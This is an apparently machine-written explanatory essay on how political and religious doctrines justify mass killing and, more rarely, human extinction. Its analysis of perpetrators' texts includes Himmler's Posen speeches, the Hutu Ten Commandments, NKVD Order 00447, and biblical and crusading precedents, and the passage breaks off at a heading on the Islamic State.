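# Ideological and religious justifications for mass killing, and how often they target humanity as a whole

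## What does it mean for an ideology to justify killing a group, or to target everyone?

Mass killing is a large, coordinated campaign of lethal violence that systematically targets civilians. According to *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022), such campaigns have killed between 80 million and 200 million people since 1900. The people who ordered and carried out the killing usually thought they had good reasons. They saw the victims as traitors to the nation, enemies of God, or a class that stood in the way of a just society, and much of this reasoning came from political and religious doctrines. Almost all doctrines that justify mass killing single out some people to die for the supposed good of others. A separate and much smaller body of thought holds that humanity as a whole should come to an end. Some philosophers have argued for this view, a few small movements have adopted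 it, and a handful of people have used violence in its name.

### Mass killing, genocide, ideology and out-group

Mass killing covers more than genocide. One of the four campaigns that Leader Maynard studies closely is the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War. The raids count as mass killing because the commanders targeted whole cities, including the civilians in them, even though they had no plan to wipe out the German or Japanese people. Researchers disagree about how many deaths make a killing "mass". Leader Maynard uses a threshold of 10,000 civilians killed a year and admits that any line is rather arbitrary. Others have chosen 50,000 over five years, 5,000 in one campaign or 1,000 a year.

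Genocide is a crime under international law. The UN Genocide Convention defines it as any of five acts meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Killing is one of these acts and preventing births within the group is another, so a state could in principle commit genocide without killing anybody.

In the most recent example, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, held in November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. *World court finds Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya population* (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2026) reports that the court had never before found a state responsible for the crime. *The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) reports that the judges split nine to six and put the number of civilians killed in the army's operations of 2016 and 2017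 at about 10,000. The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (International Court of Justice, 2026), also covers Myanmar's restrictions on Rohingya marriages and births.

The legal definition of genocide leaves out political opponents. Scholars call the mass killing of opponents "politicide", and many treat it as equivalent to genocide, although it is not genocide in law (Anderton and Brauer, *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, 2019). Cohen and Shany argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Marko Milanovic, in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), reads most of the court's definition as a restatement of settled positions.

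"Ideology" has a broad meaning and a narrow one in this field. Leader Maynard uses the broad one, defining an ideology as the distinctive political worldview of a person, group or organisation. In this sense, feminism and Nazism are both ideologies, and so is a religious worldview where it guides political action. The narrow meaning covers only tightly consistent systems with a detailed picture of the ideal society. Leader Maynard rejects it because conservatism, environmentalism and most other things commonly called ideologies do not fit it. The choice of meaning affects how we explain the actions of a general who has villagers shot because he believes they are helping the enemy. Under the narrow meaning he is simply being ruthless and practical, but under the broad one his belief that unarmed villagers are a threat may itself come from an ideology.

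An ideology justifies a killing when people can find reasons in it to think the killing is right or necessary. This holds whether those reasons motivated the killers or the killers only cited them afterwards.

A group's out-group is the people it regards as not belonging to it. Anderton and Brauer note that perpetrators assign their victims to an out-group by some mark that the victims cannot effectively shed, even by assimilating or changing their religion. Under Germany's Nuremberg Laws of 1935, for example, a baptised Christian with three Jewish grandparents was legally a Jew.

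### Why the death toll is so uncertain

Leader Maynard attributes the width of the 80-to-200-million range to poor data and disputes over what to count, and he considers the higher estimates open to criticism. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, cites 60 to 150 million for the twentieth century. Brauer, in *Mass Atrocity Economics*, gives 80 million to nearly 250 million for killings by governments alone.

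Missing records explain part of the spread. Anderton and Brauer identified close to 200 cases between 1900 and 2017 in which a state deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians, but they found fatality estimates for only 149. Their own total of about 100 million is therefore conservative.

The choice of threshold changes the number of cases considerably but the number of deaths only a little, because a few episodes account for most of the deaths. Anderton and Brauer score each episode on a logarithmic scale, and their six largest are two in China, two in the Soviet Union, and one each by Germany and Japan. Converted back into deaths, those six scores total about 73 million, nearly three quarters of all the deaths counted. The episode in China from 1949 accounts for about 35 million.

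Most of the disagreement is about how to classify a few enormous events, and famines are the hardest to classify. The political scientist R. J. Rummel counted all murder by governments, which he called "democide", and first estimated 174 million deaths for the twentieth century. He later added 38 million for the famine in Mao's China between 1958 and 1962, which he had previously entered as zero. He already knew about the famine but had changed his mind about whether its victims counted as murdered. He also added 50 million for colonial rule, and his web page *20th Century Democide* now gives a total of 262 million.

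Even the lowest of these totals is well above the 34 million battle deaths that Eswaran cites for the wars of the same century. But no mass killing on record has come close to threatening the human species. The largest single episode, in China from 1949, killed less than 2% of the world's population at the time.

### Whom a doctrine targets, and by what means

Doctrines that call for people to disappear may target a particular group, everyone except a chosen few, or everyone. Some call for killing, while others call for people to stop having children.

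| Target | By killing | By people ceasing to have children |
|---|---|---|
| A group | Nazi antisemitism, which led to the murder of some six million Jews | Nazi eugenics, under which German courts ordered the sterilisation of disabled people |
| Everyone except a chosen few | Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 | Pentti Linkola, the Finnish ecologist who wanted states to license births and shrink humanity drastically |
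| Everyone | The Gaia Liberation Front, a tiny 1990s group that proposed killing off humanity with engineered viruses | The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters choose to have no children |

Linkola fits his cell only loosely, because he was also willing to defend killing. Doctrines that would allow only a chosen few to have children, and let everyone else die out peacefully, seem to exist mostly in fiction.

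The middle row is closer to the top row than to the bottom one, because a sect that expects only its own members to survive still has an in-group, and its out-group is the rest of the world. The bottom row includes everyone, even the believers. Omnicide is the deliberate killing of all humans. Pro-extinctionism is the wider view that it would be better if humanity ceased to exist, whatever means its supporters think acceptable, so it covers both cells of the bottom row. It overlaps with antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, which would end humanity within about a lifetime if everybody acted on it.

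Nor does the right-hand column stand for gentleness. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement relies on persuasion, and the German sterilisation courts relied on force.

### Four things that "rare" can mean

The usual impression is that doctrines for killing a group are common and doctrines for ending humanity are rare. This may well be right, but it is too vague to test. It could mean that few people have ever worked out a doctrine of human extinction. It could mean that many have, in books and on internet forums, but hardly anyone believes these doctrines. It could mean that believers are fairly numerous but have no power, meaning they govern no state, command no troops and run no laboratory. Or it could mean that these doctrines have caused few deaths, however many exist and however many people believe them.

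The number of mass atrocities a type of perpetrator commits can be a poor guide to how many people it kills. Anderton and Brauer count 36 mass atrocities by states between 1989 and 2017, and 39 by rebels, militias and other non-state groups. The states killed about 1.9 million people and the other groups about 250,000. The most likely reason is that a state has an army, a police force and control of the roads. The Khmer Rouge held power in one small country, Cambodia, for less than four years, and Brauer puts the deaths there at about 2 million. A doctrine's few adherents can do enormous harm if they run a government, even though millions of adherents of another doctrine may do none.

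Counting deaths is an especially poor way to measure doctrines of extinction. A movement that persuaded half the world to stop having children would have a death count of zero. And if somebody had managed to kill everyone, no one would be left to record it, so the historical record can only show failed attempts or none at all. A low death toll in the past is some evidence that these movements had little power, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people hold the view or what a better-equipped believer might do.

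### Wanting deaths, using them and not caring about them

People who cause mass death may want the deaths for their own sake, want them as a means to something else, or be indifferent to them. One way to distinguish these attitudes is to ask what the perpetrators would do if they could have everything else they wanted with the victims still alive. Those who want the victims dead for its own sake would kill them anyway. Those for whom the deaths are a means would stop, as the Allied bombing stopped once Germany and Japan had surrendered. The indifferent would neither seek the deaths nor go to much trouble to prevent them. A colonial company that works its labourers to death because replacements are cheap is indifferent in this way.

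Cases of killing a group purely for the sake of its death are rarer than they seem. Leader Maynard observes that even the Nazis murdered Jews for a further end, which was to protect the state and the nation from a Jewish world conspiracy they believed in. That belief left few alternatives to killing, because if a people's very existence is the threat, only its disappearance can remove it. The means then becomes almost the same as the aim. Other rulers have had real alternatives. Brauer, following the economist Mario Ferrero, lists four ways a ruler can remove a people from a territory, each at a different cost: deportation within the country, exile, assimilation and extermination. A ruler who would accept any of the four wants the territory, and killing is one way to get it.

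Perpetrators' preference for easier targets does not show why they kill. Anderton and Brauer cite an analysis of 80,000 violent events in Africa between 1997 and 2010, in which governments and rebels attacked civilians more often where the logistics were easier. This looks like killing as a means to another end, but people who wanted the deaths for their own sake would also have limited men and money, and would also strike where it was easiest.

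Courts face the same difficulty. Judges can find a state guilty of genocide only if intent to destroy the group is the sole reasonable inference from the evidence. Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that this need not be the sole intent. An army may mean to destroy a group and also to drive it out or punish it collectively. The judges in the Myanmar case agreed on this distinction but disagreed about what they could infer from the evidence.

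Many of the disputed deaths, which number in the millions, involve government indifference. A government may have neither wanted a famine nor gained from it, yet continued the policies that caused it. Whether those deaths count as killings depends on whether one treats indifference as a way of killing. Defining mass killing as violence that systematically targets civilians would exclude a famine caused by pure neglect and include one that a government used as a weapon, but historians often cannot agree on which kind a particular famine was.

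Most people who call for human extinction do not value death for its own sake either. Some want suffering to stop, others want the rest of nature to recover, and many reject killing outright. If the grid counted only people who wanted deaths as an end in themselves, its top and bottom rows would both be nearly empty. The rows differ in whose disappearance the doctrine requires, whatever the reason. A person can also endanger everyone without holding such a doctrine. Leaders who risked a nuclear war against a single enemy might put all of humanity in danger while believing that nobody outside the enemy country deserved to die.

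## How do political ideologies justify killing an out-group?

Mass killing of civilians requires leaders who order it, subordinates who carry it out and a public that supports or at least tolerates it. Many of these people have everyday motives, such as ambition or fear of their superiors. But most people find killing hard, and few would agree to kill unarmed families if they saw it as murder, so an ideology offers them another way to see it. Leader Maynard argues that six ideas recur in mass killings by very different regimes, and that they are extreme versions of what people already believe about war, crime and national security. Scholars disagree about how far these ideas cause killing and how far they only excuse it, but the ideas are easy to find in what perpetrators said and wrote.

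### Six ideas that make killing seem right

Perpetrators usually describe their victims as a threat, even when the victims look harmless to outsiders. Often they have a real enemy, and their ideology presents everyone who resembles that enemy as dangerous. In 1915 Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia, the empire's enemy in the First World War. The vast majority of Armenians did not side with Russia, but the government treated the whole population as a danger. Sometimes perpetrators give their victims a name that describes them as a threat. Suharto's forces in Indonesia called the communists they targeted "gangs of security disruptors", an example from Leader Maynard's *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2014).

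Political ideologies also present killing as punishment for serious crimes, and they nearly always blame the whole group. A former member of a German police battalion that shot Jews later said he had believed the propaganda that all Jews were criminals and had caused Germany's decline, and that the thought of disobeying never entered his mind. Perpetrators can use collective guilt to justify killing old people who are too weak to be a threat, and the fear of future enemies to justify killing children who have done nothing.

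Perpetrators also deny that they share an identity with the victims. In the 2014 version of the list, Leader Maynard called this idea dehumanisation and cited General von Trotha, who commanded the German troops during the genocide of the Herero in southern Africa and declared that nobody could wage war humanely "against nonhumans". The broader 2022 version covers any denial of common links between the victims and the political community. This seems an improvement, because killers often accept that their victims are human but regard them as foreigners, traitors or class enemies to whom they owe nothing.

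The other three ideas are mainly about the killers and their actions. Leader Maynard thinks researchers have paid too little attention to this side, compared with the large literature on how killers picture their victims. One idea is that violence against civilians is dutiful, tough and soldierly, which makes reluctance a fault. Soviet party members were told to throw their "bourgeois humanitarianism out of the window" and beat down the kulaks, the peasants whom the regime classed as rich exploiters. Someone who hesitates after hearing this has to worry about looking weak or disloyal, as well as about the killing itself.

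Political ideologies also justify killing by promising enormous future benefits, which can range from a perfect society to something as ordinary as a lasting peace. According to Leader Maynard, the mistake is to treat these speculative benefits as if they were as certain as the deaths. Suppose a government kills 1,000 people because it expects this to save a million. If the killing is sure to work, it saves 1,000 lives for every one it takes. If the chance of success is one in 10,000, the expected number of lives saved is only 100, a tenth of the number killed. People who promote ideologies that promise a glorious future rarely ask followers to estimate that chance.

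Finally, perpetrators believe or claim that they have no alternative. They may appeal to military necessity, the laws of history or an unavoidable struggle between races. This can relieve them of responsibility, because events seem to have made the decision for them. Without this argument, the other ideas would not justify killing, because a government could instead lock up dangerous people, put criminals on trial and deport foreigners. Outsiders can usually see other options. The Ottoman government had several ways to guard against an Armenian revolt, and other European empires with similar worries about their minorities did not try to annihilate them.

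A killing can seem justified without all six ideas. Leader Maynard finds all of them in the major cases of the twentieth century, but their strength varies.

### Himmler's speeches at Posen

In two speeches in occupied Posen (now Poznań, Poland) in October 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke about the murder of the Jews. He addressed SS generals on 4 October and the Nazi Party's regional leaders two days later. The SS had been carrying out mass murder for about two years by then. Himmler told the generals that they would never speak of the killing in public, so the speeches are good evidence of how the leading perpetrators justified it to one another rather than to the public, although he also had an interest in making his men feel proud of what they had done.

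In a speech to senior SS officers at Posen, Himmler presented the murder of Jewish civilians as part of the defence of the home front. The passage on the Jews, which Yad Vashem publishes as *From a Speech by Himmler before Senior SS Officers in Poznan*, takes up only a few minutes of the roughly three-hour speech. Himmler argued that if Jews were still living in German cities, they would be acting as secret saboteurs and agitators during the bombing, and Germany would probably be back where it was in 1916 and 1917. His listeners would have understood this as a reference to the unrest at home on which the Nazis blamed the defeat of 1918. Elsewhere in the speech, in a passage that appears in *Excerpt from Himmler's Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen*, he also presented the invasion of the Soviet Union as defensive, saying that Hitler had struck only a few months before Stalin was ready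 to attack.

Himmler said that Germans had the right and the duty to destroy a people "that wanted to destroy us", which presented that people as both dangerous and guilty. He spent more time praising his listeners' toughness. He said most of them knew what it was like to see 100, 500 or 1,000 corpses lying together. Having endured this and "stayed decent" had made them hard, he said, and he called it a glorious page of German history that nobody would ever write. He complained that ordinary Germans approved of getting rid of the Jews but that each wanted to spare one decent Jew they knew. He thus presented sympathy for an acquaintance as a weakness that the SS had overcome.

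The appeal to necessity is clearest in the speech of 6 October. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* (2023), Himmler said he had not felt justified in killing the men and letting their children grow up to take revenge on German children and grandchildren. Killing the men could give their sons a motive for revenge, and that became a reason to kill the children too. In *Himmler's Posen speech*, Oskar Groening, a former SS man, gave a slightly different explanation for killing children. He said they were not enemies yet, but the enemy was "the blood in them", a belief that implied every Jewish child would grow up to be a threat.

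In the speech of 4 October Himmler also described his attitude to people he despised but did not see as this sort of threat. If 10,000 Russian women collapsed and died while digging an anti-tank ditch, he said, he cared only whether Germany got its ditch. He thought of Slavs as labour, and he was willing to steal any of their children who seemed to have "good blood" and raise them as Germans. He denied any common identity with either Slavs or Jews, but he concluded that every last person had to die only in the case of the Jews. This is some evidence that contempt is not enough to produce a policy of total extermination, though it was enough for Germany to let huge numbers of Slavs die.

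### The Hutu Ten Commandments

A Tutsi monarchy ruled Rwanda's Hutu majority until a revolution that began in 1959 brought Hutu leaders to power. On 1 October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. Two months later the newspaper *Kangura* published an "Appeal to the Conscience of the Hutu", which contained the Hutu Ten Commandments. They became the best-known statement of Hutu Power, the movement that wanted to keep Rwanda under Hutu control and treated all Tutsi as enemies. The full list appears in *Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza and Hassan Ngeze* (2003), a judgment of the ICTR, the United Nations court for the Rwandan genocide. Ngeze was *Kangura*'s editor.

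Most of the Hutu Ten Commandments concern marriage, money and jobs, and none tells anyone to kill. They call a Hutu man a traitor if he marries a Tutsi woman, keeps a Tutsi mistress, employs a Tutsi secretary, or lends money to a Tutsi or borrows from one. They say that the army should be entirely Hutu, that pupils and teachers should be mostly Hutu, and that Hutu should hold most of the important positions in government and the economy. The eighth commandment, the most ominous, is a single sentence demanding that Hutu stop having any pity for the Tutsi.

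The anonymous article warned that the enemy was "still there, among us" and was waiting for a better moment to decimate the Hutu. The RPF was a real army, but the article claimed that the Tutsi had been following a secret plan since 1962 and that their two weapons were money and Tutsi women. By this logic, a Tutsi wife or business partner could be a spy. The article also accused all Tutsi of dishonesty in business and reminded readers of the years when the Hutu had been servants. The commandments mainly served to break the ties between the two groups. One Tutsi witness at the trial found the rules about women the most serious, because Hutu and Tutsi shared a culture and lived in the same places. A journalist who had worked for *Kangura* testified that Hutu readers began to see Tutsi as enemies instead of fellow citizens.

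By comparison, the article contains little about future benefits, beyond keeping what the Hutu had won in 1959, and its author does not present killing as the only option left. He told readers to wake up "now or never" and take all necessary measures, which could have meant several things in 1990. The witness who objected to the rules about women thought the eighth commandment meant that Hutu could even kill Tutsi. That reading is reasonable, but he gave it after the genocide, when it would have been difficult to read the sentence any other way.

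The message became much more explicit over the next few years. The tribunal's summary of its judgment in *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2003) describes a later cover of *Kangura* on which the editors asked, beside a picture of a machete, which weapons would defeat the *inyenzi* once and for all. The word means "cockroaches", and the judges found that readers understood it to mean all Tutsi. On 4 June 1994, during the genocide, the broadcaster Kantano Habimana told listeners of the radio station RTLM that they would exterminate the *Inkotanyi*, a name for the RPF's fighters, because "they belong to one ethnic group". He advised listeners to recognise the enemy by height and the shape of the nose, which made no distinction between rebel fighters and Tutsi civilians.

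At trial, Ngeze argued that he had printed the commandments so that people could condemn them, and that other newspapers had printed them first. He added that *Kangura* had earlier published "19 Commandments" for Tutsi, supposedly written in 1962, which advised Tutsi to befriend Hutu officials, replace them and use violence if this failed. The historian Alison Des Forges testified that this document was probably anti-Tutsi propaganda. Its supposed authors were Tutsi students from the Congo, yet it called a Rwandan king a national hero even though he had severely punished their part of the Congo. If Des Forges was right, somebody had invented a Tutsi plot, and the Hutu list could then be presented as self-defence. Ngeze himself wrote in January 1991 that a Hutu extremist had composed the ten commandments in reaction to the nineteen. The trial judges concluded that both lists served to make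 Hutu fear and hate the Tutsi. According to the International Crimes Database, an appeals chamber later reversed some of the trial judges' findings and upheld others.

### Stalin's order against "anti-Soviet elements"

The victims of Stalin's Great Terror of 1937 and 1938 came from many ethnic groups, including the perpetrators' own. Beginning in 1929, the Soviet government had forced peasants onto collective farms and deported those it called kulaks. By 1937, many of the deported had served their terms or escaped. On 2 July, according to a history published by the Hoover Institution, Stalin ordered regional officials to register the kulaks and criminals who had returned home, so that three-man panels could have the most hostile ones shot. Four weeks later, Nikolai Yezhov, head of the NKVD, the Soviet security police, formalized these instructions in Order No. 00447, which is available in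 English as *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023).

Yezhov's list of targets included former kulaks, members of banned parties, people who had fought against the Bolsheviks in the civil war, tsarist officials, active clergy, robbers and horse thieves. He called them all "anti-Soviet elements". The NKVD was to shoot the "most active" and send the rest to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. He also gave each region quotas for executions and imprisonments, so the government had decided how many enemies each region contained before anyone had investigated individual cases.

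The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* puts the original quotas at about 76,000 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison. Yezhov allowed regional chiefs to lower their quotas without asking him, but they needed his permission to raise them. They kept asking to raise them, and the number shot eventually reached about five times the original quota. The NKVD's own statistics, cited in La Vie des idées (2009), give 767,397 arrests and 386,798 executions, excluding "excesses" that the authorities themselves admitted. The regional chiefs may have believed in the danger, wanted promotion or feared that a low figure would make them look soft. Because the order defined mercy as negligence, it would have encouraged chiefs with any of these motives to seek higher quotas.

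Yezhov wrote as a policeman dealing with a crime wave and, unlike Himmler, said almost nothing about honour or hardship. He claimed that the enemies had slipped into factories, railways and building sites and were behind most of the sabotage there and on the farms. The state, he wrote, had to crush them "mercilessly", protect the working people from them and end their subversion once and for all. Guilt mattered more here than in the other two cases, because nearly everyone on the list had a record of some kind, and many had already completed their sentences. Yezhov also complained that people had escaped from camps and exile, which made the failure of milder punishments an argument for shooting.

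The details of an ideology can affect how killers treat their victims' families. Yezhov told his men to leave most of the victims' relatives alone, but to register and watch them all, move some away from border areas and major cities, and send those thought capable of anti-Soviet activity to camps or labour settlements. Himmler concluded that the victims' children must die too. The Nazis saw the danger as hereditary, whereas Yezhov saw it mainly in a person's class background, past and supposed activities. Soviet policy was still harsh towards families. A separate order of August 1937, also described in La Vie des idées, targeted the wives, mistresses and ex-wives of "traitors to the homeland".

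### Ordinary morality or a new one?

According to Leader Maynard, mass killers combine ordinary beliefs with false or wildly exaggerated claims about who is dangerous. Most people already believe that a state may fight off attackers and punish criminals, and that it should put its own citizens first. They also admire brave soldiers and accept that governments must sometimes do terrible things for safety or because they have no choice. Leader Maynard calls the combination of these beliefs with false threats radicalised security politics, and its promoters security hardliners. On this account, hardliners differ from their opponents as much in what they think the facts are as in their values.

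This would help to explain how large numbers of people can come to support extreme violence within a few years. Values tend to change slowly, but factual beliefs can change quickly, especially on matters that few people can check for themselves. Leader Maynard gives the example of a local official in Myanmar who said Muslims were not welcome in his village because they were violent and had too many children. The official admitted that he had never met a Muslim, and thanked Facebook for what he believed was true information. He thought he faced a violent conspiracy, and someone who really did face one might reasonably want the army to act.

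Himmler's Posen speech of 4 October supports this view. Right after defending the extermination of the Jews, he condemned stealing from them. He said the SS had handed the victims' property to the state, and any man who had kept even one mark would die for it. He was applying a common rule against theft and corruption in the middle of a genocide, apparently without seeing anything strange in this. If he had abandoned ordinary morality altogether, he would have had no reason to care about the theft.

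But other passages fit the thesis less well. Himmler also told the generals that an SS man must be honest, decent and loyal to people of his own blood and to nobody else. Ordinary morality allows people to favour their own country, but it does not say that they owe nothing to everyone else. Soviet officials who mocked "bourgeois humanitarianism" and the author who told the Hutu to give up pity were openly rejecting a moral outlook. Himmler's insistence on secrecy also suggests that he did not expect the German public to find his reasoning as natural as he did. The perpetrators seem to have kept most of the usual virtues but felt bound to practise them towards far fewer people. This is a bigger change in values than the phrase "radicalised security" suggests, though far from a wholly new morality.

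### Utopias and founding stories

An older explanation attributes mass killing mainly to revolutionary goals. In the decades after the Second World War, Karl Popper, Isaiah Berlin and Hannah Arendt associated the worst atrocities with totalitarian movements that wanted to remake society. Eric Weitz's *A Century of Genocide* (2003) develops a similar argument by comparing the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and the former Yugoslavia. Weitz argues that these regimes pursued "utopias of race and nation" and attacked the people who seemed to have no place in the purified society of the future. Ben Kiernan's *Blood and Soil* (2007) finds that racism, territorial expansion, an obsession with purity and a cult of farming recur across genocides. The cult of farming is clear in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities and forced their inhabitants to grow rice.

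The three texts offer only limited support for the idea that perpetrators justify killing mainly through visions of a new society. Yezhov did not mention the communist future in the opening pages of Order 00447, where he set out his reasons. The Hutu article defended a revolution that was already three decades old. Himmler described a future Germanic empire, but he justified killing the Jews mainly by what he said they would do if they lived. Leader Maynard argues that even the Stalinist terror was basically an attempt to secure the Soviet state. He adds that a theory built on utopias has trouble explaining cases such as the Allied bombing of cities or the massacres of Maya villagers in Guatemala, whose perpetrators wanted to win a war.

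Yet revolutionary goals may have shaped who came to be seen as an enemy in the first place. The kulaks whom Yezhov feared in 1937 were hostile or on the run largely because the state had taken their farms and deported them to build a socialist countryside. Likewise, the Nazis could see a Jewish child as a threat to Germany's future only if they believed that future depended on racial purity. Leader Maynard accepts that ideas about security always depend on a wider view of what the community is for, so his disagreement with Weitz and Kiernan is partly one of emphasis. Utopian goals help explain who is targeted, while fears about security help explain why leaders decide that those people must be killed at that moment.

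In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), Scott Straus asks why many countries go through war and ethnic tension without a genocide. He compares Rwanda and Sudan with Ivory Coast, Mali and Senegal, which had serious armed conflicts in which genocide might have seemed possible but did not happen. He attributes much of the difference to founding narratives, the stories leaders tell about whom the country belongs to and what the state is for. If these stories present the country as belonging to one group, other groups can look like a danger to the nation in a crisis. Genocide is harder to justify when the stories include several groups from the beginning, because a leader who wants to destroy one of them has to contradict the founding narrative. Ivory Coast's first president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, promoted dialogue and cooperation among ethnic groups, and Straus thinks this legacy restrained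 politicians decades later, even when some of them were stirring up hostility towards northerners and immigrants.

The Hutu Ten Commandments fit this account closely. The tenth requires Hutu at every level to learn about the revolution of 1959, the referendum of 1961 and "the Hutu ideology", and declares that any Hutu who persecutes another for teaching them is a traitor. The author evidently thought the story of how the Hutu won their country needed constant repetition. Despite this match, Straus's theory is hard to test. Five countries are a small sample, and most countries have several competing stories about their origins. It is much easier to see which story prevailed after a crisis than to predict it beforehand. Straus also recognises other restraints, such as an economy that large-scale violence would ruin.

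In all these cases the perpetrators said that the killing was for somebody's good. Himmler told his generals that they had carried out their task "in a spirit of love for our people". From February 1991 every cover of *Kangura* described the paper as the voice that awakens and defends the majority people, meaning the Hutu. Yezhov said the mass shootings he ordered were in defence of Soviet workers. The six ideas need a beneficiary, because a threat has to endanger someone and a sacrifice has to be for someone's sake. Anyone using them to justify killing all of humanity would first have to explain who would benefit.

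## How do religious doctrines justify killing outsiders, and does religion make it more likely?

Religious doctrines justify killing with many of the same ideas as political ones, including self-defence, collective guilt and the claim that mercy is a fault. Unlike secular ideologies, they can also present killing as a way to serve God, earn one's own salvation or protect other people's souls. Scholars disagree about whether this makes religion especially dangerous, partly because believers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same sacred texts.

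### The ban in Deuteronomy

In the Hebrew Bible, *herem*, often translated as "the ban", means giving something over to God completely, which in war usually means destroying it. In Deuteronomy 7, Moses tells the Israelites to do this to the seven nations living in the land God has promised them, and to show no mercy. In Deuteronomy 20, he allows distant cities to surrender and do forced labour. If they refuse, the Israelites are to kill only the men. Inside the promised land, they must kill everything that breathes, because the inhabitants would otherwise teach them to worship other gods.

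In 1 Samuel 15, the prophet Samuel gives King Saul God's order to kill every Amalekite, including the infants, and their cattle, because the Amalekites had attacked Israel on its way out of Egypt, some four centuries earlier by the Bible's chronology. Saul spares the Amalekite king and the best of the animals, and God rejects him as king for following his own judgement instead of the order. Samuel appeals to God's command and never argues that the infants are dangerous or that killing them will do any good.

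Most archaeologists doubt that the Israelites ever carried out the conquest described in the Book of Joshua. Kathleen Kenyon, who excavated Jericho in the 1950s, concluded that its walls had fallen long before any Israelites could have arrived. By then, the city of Ai had also lain in ruins for about a thousand years. Hazor did burn in the thirteenth century BCE, and its excavator Amnon Ben-Tor attributes the fire to the Israelites, but others disagree. The Bible also contains evidence against a complete extermination. The Book of Judges opens with a list of Canaanite towns that the Israelites failed to clear, and Amalekites are raiding again after Saul has supposedly killed them all. Moses also forbids the Israelites to marry members of the seven nations they are told to destroy, a rule that would be unnecessary if everyone in those nations were going to be killed.

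Many scholars think that writers in the seventh century BCE composed most of Deuteronomy to argue for religious purity in their own time, when the seven nations no longer existed as separate peoples. But the idea of the ban did exist in the region. On a stone from the ninth century BCE, King Mesha of Moab, one of Israel's neighbours, used the biblical word for the ban when he boasted that he had killed all 7,000 inhabitants of an Israelite town because he had devoted it to his god. His account is no more reliable than the Book of Joshua, since he also claimed that Israel had perished forever.

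People can treat a massacre as a precedent even if it never happened. In October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Israelis to remember what Amalek, a biblical enemy of the Israelites, had done to them. South Africa quoted the remark in its genocide case against Israel. Netanyahu's office replied that he had been describing Hamas, not the Palestinians, and that Jews have long used "Amalek" for those who try to destroy them.

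### Heresy and the Albigensian Crusade

Pope Innocent III called for the Albigensian Crusade in 1208, after the murder of his legate in southern France, where many people followed or tolerated preachers whom the Church considered heretics. Later writers call these heretics Cathars and say they believed an evil power had made the material world, though some historians doubt that they ever formed an organised church. Innocent had compared heresy to treason in a decree of 1199. He now told knights to attack heretics more fearlessly than they attacked Muslims, because he considered heretics worse. He promised crusaders forgiveness for their sins and let them seize the lands of lords who protected heretics.

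The main argument for killing heretics was that they could lead other people to lose their salvation. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that if rulers are right to execute people who forge money, they have even more reason to execute people who corrupt the faith, on which the life of the soul depends. He wanted the Church to warn heretics twice before they were executed.

On 22 July 1209 the crusaders stormed the town of Béziers and massacred its inhabitants, most of whom were Catholics. The bishop had brought a list of about 220 heretics and asked the Catholics to hand them over or leave, but they refused. The legate Arnaud Amalric is famous for supposedly telling the soldiers, "Kill them. The Lord knows those that are his." The only source for this is Caesarius of Heisterbach, a German monk who wrote about a decade later and presented it as hearsay. In his story, Arnaud feared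 that heretics would pretend to be Catholics until the army left.

Arnaud's report to the pope contains no such order. He and his fellow legate wrote that camp followers attacked while the barons were still discussing how to save the Catholics, and that the army killed almost 20,000 people regardless of rank, sex or age. That number is probably too high. Arnaud described the massacre as divine vengeance and expressed no regret, so although the famous line may be an invention, it is close to his attitude.

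Crusaders sometimes offered to spare heretics who returned to the Church, as they did at Minerve in 1210. According to the chronicler Peter of les Vaux-de-Cernay, a knight complained that the prisoners would convert out of fear, and Arnaud told him not to worry because very few would. Very few did, and the crusaders burned about 140 people.

### The Taiping war against demons

Hong Xiuquan was a village schoolteacher in southern China who had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations. He concluded from a vision and a Christian pamphlet that he was the younger brother of Jesus, and he believed God had given him a sword to drive demons out of the world. At first the demons were mainly idols and the spirits behind them. By the time his followers rose against the Qing dynasty in 1851 and founded the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom, they also used the word "demons" for the Manchus, the north-eastern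 people the dynasty came from, and for anyone who fought for it.

In an 1852 proclamation, the Taiping leaders Yang Xiuqing and Xiao Chaogui wrote that the Manchus descended from a white fox and a red dog. They offered high office to anyone who brought them the emperor's head. Much of the proclamation is about earthly complaints, such as corrupt officials, famine and the rule that Chinese men wear their hair in the Manchu style. When the Taiping army took Nanjing in March 1853, it killed nearly all the Manchus in the garrison quarter, including the women and children. Estimates of the dead run to tens of thousands.

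The Taiping commandments forbade killing, on the grounds that all people were brothers and children of one God. This did not protect the Manchus, because the Taiping considered them demons, not people. The belief in universal brotherhood may even have made it more useful to call the Manchus demons, since the Taiping needed a reason to exclude them.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes over twenty million deaths to the Taiping Rebellion and describes it as a holy war to cleanse the world of demons. But the death toll is a poor measure of the doctrine's effect, because most of the victims died of hunger and disease, and the Qing armies, which had no such doctrine, also massacred people on an enormous scale.

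### The Islamic State's case against the Yazidis

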